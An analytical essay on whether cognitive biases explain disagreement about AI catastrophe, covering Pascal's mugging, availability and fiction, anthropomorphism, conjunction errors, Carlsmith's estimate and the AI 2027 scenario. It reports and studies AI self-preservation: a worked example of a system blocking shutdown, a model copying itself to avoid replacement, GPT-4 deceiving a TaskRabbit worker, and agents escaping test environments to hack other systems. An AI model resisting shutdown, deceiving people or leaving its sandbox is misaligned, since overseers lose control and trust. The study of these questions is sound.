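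Nobody is obliged to take the job just because it would save 80 lives in expectation, either. This person's work has a 99.999999% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. If a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000, someone who gives it $10,000 a year for 40 years will also save about 80 people, and can be nearly sure of it. The two options are equally good in terms of expected value, but many thoughtful people would prefer giving to the malaria charity.

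### Which standard does the mugger's victim break?

Tversky and Kahneman's subjects broke Bayes' rule when they ignored the proportion of engineers. Pascal, by contrast, correctly applies the rule of maximizing expected value, and someone who dismisses the mugger breaks that rule. Calling Pascal's choice an error requires a different rule, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

One possible rule is to ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in a million. Under that rule, the person in the example should ignore the 80 lives. But a million such people, if their efforts added up, would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, so an organization that employed them all should go ahead. The rule's result therefore depends on whether one counts the workers singly or together.

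Another proposed solution caps how good or bad an outcome can be, so the mugger can't keep raising his offer forever. But near the cap, additional deaths hardly count. This closely resembles scope insensitivity, which writers concerned about AI risk regard as a mistake.

Giving up expected value altogether also leads to problems. Suppose someone can save one person for certain, and is then offered a series of trades, each of which halves the chance of success and quadruples the number saved. Many people would accept a coin toss for four lives over one life for sure. Each later trade is just as favourable, since it also doubles the expected number of lives saved. But after 66 trades, they would have about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving about 5 × 10³⁹ people. Anyone who finds that absurd must either refuse one of the trades and explain why it was worse than the one before, or deny that a series of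 improvements adds up to an improvement. Philosophers have proved that every response to this kind of problem has some consequence that is hard to accept.

Yudkowsky saw this difficulty in 2007. He was sure he wouldn't pay the mugger, and would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than hand over five dollars. But he couldn't identify the standard by which the formal answer was wrong, and he asked whether he might be the one making the mistake. Disagreement about the mugger is a dispute in decision theory. Experiments on human judgment can't settle it, because an experimenter must first decide which answer to count as correct.

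Large stakes might still bias people by leading them to overestimate a probability, which would be an error under any of these rules. Bostrom writes that perhaps the strongest reason for judging existential risk "significant" is "the extreme magnitude of the values at stake". The size of a loss can make a risk worth attention without making the loss more likely, but a careless reader could confuse the two. An experimenter could test for this by describing the same danger with different numbers of victims and asking people how probable it is. The closest evidence points the other way, since the course in expected value that Coleman and colleagues tested lowered people's estimates of extinction risk.

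*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* objects that when philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, it is usually unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't. The first view is a claim about AI, so Pascal's mugging has no bearing on it. Those who hold the second view need a rule that permits ignoring the probability they accept. Several respectable rules permit ignoring a probability of one in a quadrillion, but a rule that ignores only probabilities below one in a million does not permit ignoring a probability of 1%.

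## Availability, science fiction and human-like machines

Many concerned writers put p(doom) at 10% or more, which Pascal's mugging can't explain. Skeptics often attribute these estimates to science fiction. They argue that people have watched so many machines rise up on screen that a real uprising is easy to imagine, and that people mistake that ease for likelihood.

This explanation relies on the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the letter R. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people guess the opposite because words like "rope" are easier to think of than words like "park".

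### Murder, diabetes and the newspapers

The best-known evidence that availability distorts judgments of risk is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). In one experiment, 40 people learned that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. The researchers also counted the deaths that a local newspaper had reported.

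| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Deaths reported in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Murder | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |

Participants generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, so even their estimate for murder was too low, by a factor of about 2. Their estimate for diabetes was too low by a factor of 18. Diabetes killed twice as many people as murder, but participants thought it killed a quarter as many.

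In 1979, Combs and Slovic followed this up by counting reports of deaths in two newspapers. According to Yudkowsky, the errors in people's estimates correlated with selective reporting at .85 and .89, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This doesn't prove that the newspapers caused the errors, since editors and readers may find the same deaths interesting.

The finding has also held up less well than its fame suggests. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched for later versions of the 1978 study and found two that had also measured media coverage, with 45 participants in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. The media over-represented dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the American participants of 1978 overestimated dramatic causes compared with undramatic ones. Together, the three sets of estimates were about seven times as probable if drama made no difference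 as if it did. People's estimates did follow the number of deaths they could recall among people they knew. Pachur suggests that people may discount media examples because they consider them a poor guide.

So people don't automatically base probability estimates on what they see in the media. AI could still be an exception, because nobody knows a victim of an AI takeover and films may be the only examples that come to mind. Someone estimating deaths from diabetes, by contrast, can think of relatives and neighbours.

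### Pinker's argument from imagination

Pinker's essay comparing AI to the Y2K bug contains the fullest version of the skeptics' argument. Pinker writes that people are bad at judging small probabilities, so they play out scenarios in their minds instead. If a film plot is as easy to imagine as a genuine hazard, it may seem as probable and worry them as much. Pinker thinks negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good, inflates their estimates further. Commentators also have an incentive to be gloomy, because people take prophets of doom seriously and consider calmer writers naive. Stories of inventors punished for their arrogance go back to Pandora and Icarus, and Pinker counts more than 250 Hollywood films about the end of the world.

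Pinker also argues that nobody can measure the probability of such an event by replaying history and counting the outcomes, so any figure reflects only how confident someone feels. By the same reasoning, a skeptic who gives extinction by AI a one-in-a-million chance is also reporting a feeling, which may come from failing to imagine how a catastrophe could happen.

How easily people can imagine a danger does not show whether it is real. Hollywood has also made films about nuclear war and climate change, which Pinker considers serious threats. He distinguishes them from AI with arguments about engineering and human nature, which would be just as strong if nobody had made a film about robots.

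The political scientist Daniel Drezner thinks experts rely on fiction too. His *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* cites an investor's warning in the *Financial Times* that compared AI to both *Jurassic Park* and dangerous virus research. Drezner thinks people borrow examples from novels and films because history has few examples of new technologies that threaten everyone. He is surprised that they don't do it more often.

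The availability heuristic is hard to use against either camp because it could bias people in either direction. Concerned writers argue that people worry too little because no one remembers a human extinction, while skeptics argue that people worry too much because they easily recall films like *The Terminator*. Both effects may exist, and neither camp can tell which is larger without measuring them.

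### Tigers, mole-rats and Skynet

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, compare extinction threats to endangered species. The public cares a great deal about Siberian tigers and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat, although both are endangered. Agar and Vilaça think Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, attracts concern among extinction threats as the tiger does among endangered species. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", and fear that people worry about Skynet at the expense of climate change, which deserves that worry.

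They distinguish worry that grows because of new evidence from worry that grows for other reasons. In the television series *The Last of Us*, a mutated fungus infects people and nearly wipes out humanity. The popularity of the series is no reason to fear the fungus, but a careful study documenting infections in mice would be. They conjecture that ChatGPT's achievements justified a little more worry about superintelligence, and that some of the recent increase in worry has come from stories.

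However, they decline to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without an estimate, they can argue that some of the worry has a bad source, but not that people worry too much overall. They acknowledge a similar point about climate change, where *The Day After Tomorrow* may have brought public concern closer to the right level even though it showed a sudden ice age that climate scientists don't consider a serious possibility.

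### Concerned writers made the charge first

Yudkowsky complained about science fiction years before Pinker did. In 2007 he wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first response was a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He called this generalizing from fictional evidence, which means treating events in a story as if they had happened. People don't believe the films, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date Skynet starts its nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But they still bring up that war in discussions of AI as though it were a historical case.

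Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence too. Someone had argued that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, because an advanced character in a novel by Vernor Vinge wasn't very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending a person who didn't exist.

The worst effect of borrowing a novelist's imagination, he thought, was that people stop using their own. He also objected that a story can't express uncertainty. A novelist has to choose one future and fill it with detail, and a reader who starts from that future has skipped most of the work of forecasting. Yudkowsky measured this work in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds of a claim. Suppose that the plot of *The Matrix* is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely futures. After 98 bits of evidence in its favour, its odds are

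2⁻¹⁰⁰ × 2⁹⁸ = 1 to 4

and another 8 bits make them 64 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is needed to make the plot worth discussing, and only a little more to make it almost certain. Someone who begins by asking whether machines will keep people in capsules has none of those first 98 bits. The same test applies to any detailed takeover story that a concerned writer tells, and a vivid detail may also make a story seem more probable when it should do the opposite.

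Writers concerned about AI risk also argue that films make people less worried. Bostrom once asked when anybody had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. He thought this might be much more likely than human heroes beating an army of robots, but that it would be dull to watch. People who have seen the heroes win many times might expect to have a reasonable chance of winning themselves.

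Familiar plots can also make a warning sound silly. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer skluug, thinks science fiction has damaged work on AI risk. Piper says people imagine robots that hate humanity and attack it with guns, and naturally find this ridiculous. If Piper is right, science fiction triggers the absurdity heuristic, and a film that supposedly frightened one person may lead another to dismiss the danger.

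### Skynet's motive

Skluug thinks that concerned writers have misremembered the film. Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first *Terminator*, it decides to exterminate people because it regards them all as a threat, and in the sequel it attacks after its operators panic and try to switch it off. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL likewise turns on its crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission. The speech comparing humanity to a plague comes from *The Matrix*.

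Skynet's reasoning resembles instrumental convergence, a serious argument that systems with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Skluug reduces the case for concern to two claims, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals, and thinks these claims also explain why stories like Skynet's seem plausible enough to film.

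The resemblance is weak evidence that films caused the concern, because a researcher may have taken the idea from a screenwriter or both may have noticed the same problem. The argument also differs from the films in ways that are hard to attribute to their influence. In *The Terminator*, humans and machines are roughly evenly matched, whereas many concerned writers expect a superintelligence to win easily. Skluug suggests that these writers should call the real danger "worse than Terminator".

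Even if films do make people worry about AI, the danger may be real. Skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on how asteroid detection won political support. Astronomers had seen a comet hit Jupiter, and then *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew public attention to asteroids, which had been just as dangerous before the films came out.

### What experiments on fiction have found

Most people have seen a film about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 survey in which 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. Exposure this common can't explain much of the disagreement about AI risk, because most skeptics have presumably seen these films too. The news may even have made people less worried, since an analysis of New York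 Times articles found consistently more optimism than pessimism about AI.

Some surveys have found that people who watch a lot of science fiction view AI differently from people who don't, but the films may not be the cause, because people choose what they watch. Someone already uneasy about technology may enjoy films about killer robots. To find out whether the films change people's views, researchers have to control what people see or when they think about it.

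The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, writing in Good Authority, describe asking a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their opinions on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Half the participants first answered questions about which science fiction films and series they had seen, which reminded them of killer robots. The other half answered those questions afterwards. Neither the reminder nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference overall. But participants who had seen the most science fiction opposed the weapons more than others did, and even more strongly if the film questions came first.

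That last result supports the skeptics' charge better than the overall finding does. Many people who write about superintelligence know science fiction well, so they may resemble the fans more than the average American. But many programmers who dismiss the danger also know science fiction well. The participants were also judging whether a kind of weapon was acceptable, and a person can oppose killer robots without expecting them to exterminate humanity.

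In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 students a whole film. Of these, 29 watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an aging jewel thief befriends his household robot, and 27 watched a film about the inventor of a time machine. The *Robot and Frank* group rated their understanding of what such robots could do for elderly people about one point higher on a five-point scale. Their willingness to use one was only 0.16 points higher, which could easily have been chance. The results were much the same two weeks later. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of the robots may have attracted some students and put others off. With so few students, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and it didn't test how a film about a murderous robot would affect viewers.

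Direct warnings may have more influence than stories. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The result for fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive. The result on society is the most reliable of the three because only that question stayed the same before and after reading.

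These experiments give little support to the idea that a film frightens the general public into expecting catastrophe, though they can't rule out a gradual effect over many years. None of them tested AI researchers or measured anyone's p(doom), so the same claim about experts remains a conjecture.

### Do dangerous machines need human drives?

Skeptics also accuse concerned writers of anthropomorphism, or attributing human characteristics to things that aren't human. This is a different mistake from relying on availability, because someone who had never seen a film could still imagine a frightening machine and wrongly give it the ambitions of a human conqueror.

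Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, argues that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In his view, evolution gave humans both intelligence and a drive to dominate, but an engineer can build intelligence without that drive. He finds it telling that few people who predict AI doom imagine a machine that solves problems and has no wish to rule. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from *Enlightenment Now*, he compares their fear to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and carry off cattle.

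Pinker's central claim is that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Writers concerned about AI risk agree that intelligence doesn't determine a machine's goals, but they draw the opposite lesson, because a very intelligent machine that needn't want power also needn't care about people. Pinker answers that a truly intelligent system would understand what people meant by their instructions and balance one goal against another. But his own distinction implies that a machine could understand exactly what people wanted without wanting it too.

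Whether or not some writers imagine an alpha male, the argument about shutdown needs no such creature. Suppose a system has a task that it will complete with 90% probability if people leave it running, and that there is a 10% chance they will switch it off first. Its chance of success is

- 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% if it lets them
- 90% if it can prevent them

A system that chooses actions only by their chance of completing its task will prevent its own shutdown, even if it has no fear of death or wish to rule. Similarly, a chess program protects its queen without having any feelings about it.

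The word "only" matters here, because a system that also assigns a penalty to defying its operators will let them switch it off if that penalty outweighs nine percentage points of success. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that intelligent systems pursue a single goal so relentlessly. In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay by Amanda Gefter published in Quanta Magazine in April 2026, Mitchell says that if you ask someone to fetch a cup of coffee, they don't start accumulating all the world's resources and making sure that nobody can stop them.

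This is a good reason to doubt that extreme behaviour follows from intelligence alone. But the argument relies on human behaviour to predict what a machine will do, which is what Pinker accuses concerned writers of doing. People who fetch coffee have many other aims, including staying on good terms with their colleagues. Whether an AI system has comparable aims depends on how its developers trained it.

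Mitchell also cites the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks the monomaniac in these stories is really a large corporation, which pursues shareholder value no matter what it destroys. Chiang means this as a criticism of people who fear AI, but a corporation is also a real example of something that pursues goals and resists being shut down without human instincts.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, gave Gefter the standard reply to Mitchell. He said an intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realize it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo disagrees. He thinks a system can care about surviving only if it has something like a body, which it must constantly maintain or lose. On this view, survival has to be the main goal, not a means to another one. He may be right about caring,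 but a system could resist shutdown without caring about anything, and that would be the same problem for the people trying to switch it off.

Mitchell's own bias explanation is that people see a survival instinct in chatbots because chatbots use language so well. Nobody worries that a video generator will resist being switched off. Hou and colleagues tested a related idea, that human-like descriptions of AI mislead the public. They gave 718 Americans one of two versions of articles about AI. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Across both kinds of AI in the articles, the results favoured no difference on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control, and were inconclusive on the other. A single reading may be too short to have an effect,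 and talking to a chatbot every day may affect people more than reading about one.

### Scare stories and real incidents

Gefter's essay treats frightening accounts of AI as a kind of fiction. In one, GPT-4 hires a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle designed to keep out robots, and tells the worker that it has a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told this story on television as proof that AI can manipulate people. Gefter checked the transcripts and found that the researchers had told the model to hire someone, supplied an account, a false name and a credit card, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track.

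In another account, Hinton told an audience in London that a chatbot had copied itself to a different server to avoid being replaced. Gefter found transcripts in which researchers had ordered a model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered and that it must repeat the goal at every step. Hinton told Gefter that his source was a paragraph in Anthropic's published documentation for Claude 4.

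Gefter is right that leaving out the instructions changes what these stories show. A model told to pursue a goal at all costs may resist replacement even if it would never do so unprompted, so its resistance is weak evidence of a will to survive. An account that omits the instructions works much like fictional evidence, even though the events happened. Gefter suspects that AI companies like such stories because they make the product sound powerful.

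In the essay, Mitchell concludes that there is no reason to fear that AI systems will develop a will to live and then trick or destroy people, "unless, of course, we tell them to". That is a large exception, since people routinely give AI agents goals. Mitchell also says that systems released into the real world could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

Later in 2026, AI companies disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Someone who worries about AI because of these incidents is not generalizing from fiction. By Agar and Vilaça's standard for the fungus, the incidents resemble the infected mice. They also weaken some older reassurances, such as Pinker's 2018 observation in Popular Science that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". Hacking outside systems isn't taking over a lab, but it shows that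 AI agents don't always stay where their developers put them.

The incidents don't show that the agents wanted to survive or to dominate anyone. Gefter's question about the TaskRabbit story, what people had told the agent to do, applies to each of them. If people told the agent to break into the system it attacked, the incident shows mainly that it had the skill. If it broke in because that helped with some other task, it did what instrumental convergence predicts, and the absence of human drives is not reassuring.

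How much the incidents should raise anyone's p(doom) depends on the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable they are if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. A skeptic like Newport can expect careless companies to lose control of hacking agents now and then without expecting extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio is 2. A skeptic who began at 1% should then move to about 2%, and a concerned writer who began at 20% should move to about 33%. They would still disagree, even though both had responded correctly to the same news.

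Through availability, real incidents can also mislead people about how common they are, as tornadoes and murders did in the 1978 study. A dramatic hack is easy to remember, and nobody reports the many times an agent finished its task and stopped. To estimate how often agents misbehave, we would need to know how many times companies had run them under similar conditions and how many incidents nobody noticed.

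## Conjunction errors and multi-step arguments

Anyone who tells a story about how AI might destroy humanity has to supply details, such as which company builds the system and how people lose control of it. Details make the story easier to imagine, but each one also gives it another way to turn out wrong. Probability theory states this as a rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy. Skeptics say a related mistake makes the case for AI catastrophe persuasive, because the case has many steps and a vivid story hides how unlikely it is that all of them will happen. Writers concerned about AI risk reply that one can make any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

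### Linda and the diplomats

In the best-known experiment, students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports that 88 students ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable, and 89% put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first statement can't be more probable than the second. The students seem to have judged by resemblance, because Linda sounds more like a feminist than a bank teller.

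Expertise did little to prevent the error. Doctoral students in decision science made it about as often as beginners, and physicians made it 91% of the time when they ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. The rate was lower, at 36%, among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated the two statements about Linda side by side.

The experiment closest to AI forecasting tested 115 forecasters, most of them professional analysts, at a conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would also occur. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion supplied a reason for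 the suspension, which made the combination seem more than three times as likely as the suspension alone.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination or show that something was feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to judge probability. They noted that a lawyer who guesses at a motive may make a case more convincing, even though the guess can only make the case less likely to be true.

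### What "probable" means to the reader

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer doubt that most people who read the Linda problem made a mistake. People assume that whoever asks a question has included information for a reason. If "probable" had its mathematical meaning, the description of Linda would be unnecessary, because "bank teller" is at least as probable as "feminist bank teller" whatever she is like. So readers take "probable" to mean something like "plausible" or "believable", and a feminist bank teller is a more plausible match for the description.

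To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The ‘Conjunction Fallacy’ Revisited*, gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain "probability" to someone who didn't know the word. Fifteen of the students broke the conjunction rule. The group gave 39 paraphrases, only 7 of them mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. People also make errors less often when asked how many women out of a hundred fit each statement, a question that is harder to misread.

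An earlier experiment by Tversky and Kahneman answers part of this objection, because it never used the word "probable". Students learned that an experimenter would roll a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times. They would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% bet on GRGRRR over RGRRR. The longer sequence is the shorter one with an extra green at the front, so it can never appear without the shorter one. Starting from any given roll, the chances are

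- RGRRR: (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) ≈ 0.82%
- GRGRRR: (1/3)⁴ × (2/3)² ≈ 0.55%

The longer sequence looks more like what a mostly green die would produce, but students who chose it lowered their chance of winning the bet. So the error is real, though misreading may still have inflated the 89% figure in the Linda problem. Misreading is also a weaker explanation for the forecasters' error, because they gave their answers as percentages.

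None of these experiments shows that concerned writers commit the conjunction fallacy in the strict sense, which would mean rating a detailed takeover story as more probable than an AI catastrophe of any kind. An experimenter could test for this by repeating the Istanbul study with one group judging the story and another judging the bare outcome. Skeptics usually make the milder claim that people overestimate the chance that every step in an argument will hold. Tversky and Kahneman found evidence of that too. When seven independent events each have a 90% probability, people tend to overestimate the chance that all seven will occur, which is 48%.

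### Carlsmith's six steps

Yudkowsky applied the fallacy to futurists early on, asking readers in *Conjunction Fallacy* how many details their favourite futurist tacked onto "their amazing, futuristic predictions". A writer concerned about AI risk can meet that challenge by listing the steps in the argument and multiplying their probabilities, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did in 2021. Carlsmith divided the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each one a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened.

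| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands strategy and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power against people's wishes but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
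| Some systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each of the six steps has a probability of at least 40%, but multiplied together they give about 5%. A reader who heard the steps as a story and found each one believable might well have guessed a higher figure. This is the best support for the skeptics' charge, although Carlsmith had already done the multiplication they ask for and still considered the risk serious.

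In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He gave only the new total, but fairly small changes to the steps are enough to produce it. For example,

0.75 × 0.92 × 0.46 × 0.75 × 0.46 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

No step here has changed by more than 12 percentage points, which is less than most people's uncertainty about any one of them. A multi-step estimate can therefore double even when no single step changes much. Carlsmith advised readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

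### The AI 2027 scenario

Most people encounter the case for AI catastrophe as a story. One of the most widely read is AI 2027, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it builds increasingly powerful AI systems. In the darker of its two endings, an AI has remade the Earth by 2035 and keeps human-like creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves.

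The scenario reminded Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, of the Linda problem. He calls it "a house of improbable longshots" and supposes that it needs eight independent events, each with a 5% chance:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

That is about 1 in 26 billion, and Marcus concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid. He calls 5% generous, but the result is so small almost entirely because of that number. If each event had a 50% chance, the combined probability would be 0.4%, and at 80% it would be 17%. He also assumes the events are independent "for simplicity", although a breakthrough in one system would presumably make its successor more likely.

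Marcus's specific objections are more useful because they can be checked against later evidence. He doubted the scenario's prediction that AI agents would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. He may have been right about the date. But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimization tasks. A one-in-twenty chance is now far too low for that step, even if it came late. Marcus's worry about reliability still has some merit, because METR's longest time horizon, 27 hours, is for tasks that a model completes only half the time.

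He also pointed out that companies can generate practice problems in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers, whereas nobody can check an answer about what would happen in a drone war between India and Pakistan. This is a good reason to expect uneven progress. However, METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

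Nobody has yet seen the scenario's later steps, such as an AI that does research better than any human and deceives its makers on the way to taking over. That system doesn't appear in the scenario until September 2027, so its absence in December 2026 is weak evidence against the forecast.

In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project answered a similar objection from a reader who had written an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay everything. The group agreed that this could happen, and said its median forecast was later than its modal one. The mode is the most likely date, and the median is the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and 15% in each of the next two years, with the remaining 50% spread thinly over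 later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

The group explained the gap with an example. If a crash, a war and serious unrest each have a 30% chance, a story about the most likely course of events will leave out all three. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

The three events probably aren't independent, since a war over Taiwan would very likely crash the market. If they always occurred together, the figure would be only 30%. Either way, the reply concedes Marcus's point that the story is unlikely to come true as written.

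The ending can still be likely, because many of the details are optional. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), praises the scenario but disputes much of its plot, including the single dominant American company, China's falling behind and the secrecy of the most advanced models. He remains deeply pessimistic about superintelligence, so for him the danger doesn't depend on those details. Marcus's multiplication applies only to the steps that are necessary for a catastrophe.

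### Nate Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky calls the opposite error the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making an event look improbable by splitting it into many steps and giving each too low a conditional probability. His main example is from politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each:

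0.5⁶ ≈ 2%

Trump won the nomination in 2016. This alone doesn't show that Silver reasoned badly, since events with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty. Better evidence is that when Trump had passed four of the six stages, prediction markets gave him a 74% chance, while Silver's estimates implied 25%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than expected, and so more likely to survive the next two.

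Yudkowsky describes three errors in estimating the probability of a multi-step argument. Forecasters may not revise their view of the world enough after imagining that the early steps have happened. They may treat a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. And they may avoid probabilities near 100% because these sound overconfident, so that adding more steps drives the combined probability towards zero. The table shows the size of this last effect.

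| Probability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

In a ten-step argument, someone who gives each step a probability of 80% ends up with 11% for the conclusion, while someone who gives each step 95% ends up with 60%. Few people can tell by introspection whether they are 80% or 95% sure of something they have never seen happen.

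The multiplication itself is not a fallacy. For three steps, the correct formula is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The difficulty lies in the words "given A". Suppose a forecaster thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of four steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying those figures gives 6%. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, which raises the chance of the second step to 82%. The third then has an 89% chance and the fourth 90%:

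0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 ≈ 33%

The forecaster who ignores the connection between the steps is wrong by a factor of five.

It is less clear how often people make this mistake. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another reader recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments, had used the method all the time. Yudkowsky also picked Silver's case after it had gone wrong. Without a count of how staged estimates have turned out, the "multiple-stage fallacy" is a list of possible errors, and a critic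 still has to find one of them in the estimate.

### Many routes to one outcome

A disjunction is a claim that at least one of several things will happen. Yudkowsky argues that extinction within a century is a disjunctive event, because any one of several dangers could cause it, including some that nobody has foreseen. People tend to underestimate such chances. If humanity faces seven independent dangers and each has a 10% chance of destroying it, the chance that at least one does is

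1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

Here the bias leads people to worry too little, and it also affects how much they will pay for protection. In a study that Yudkowsky cites, business students about to visit Thailand would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance covering the whole trip. The whole-trip policy was worth more but was harder to picture.

Eli Lifland, who helped write AI 2027, thinks the same problem affects Carlsmith's estimate. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland objects that the six steps list what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when one could instead list what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland suspects that Carlsmith's framing biases readers towards low numbers, and says Soares has raised a similar concern. If lasting safety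 needs five things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of achieving it is only about a third.

The alternative framing, a long list of dangers, can mislead in the same way as a long list of necessary steps. People who hesitate to give any step 99% may also hesitate to give a far-fetched danger 0.1%. Suppose the seven dangers above really have a 3% chance each, and a forecaster rounds each up to 10%. The true total is 19%, but the forecaster reports 52%. In his criticism of staged estimates, Harms gives the example of someone who assumes a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years and ends up with a 63% chance of extinction, without having learned anything about AI.

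Connections between the dangers also matter, but they lower the total risk. In the example where AI is either hard or easy to control, suppose the four events are routes to catastrophe, each sufficient on its own. Treating them as independent gives a 94% chance of disaster. The correct figure is 67%, because the routes tend to fail together in the worlds where AI is easy to control.

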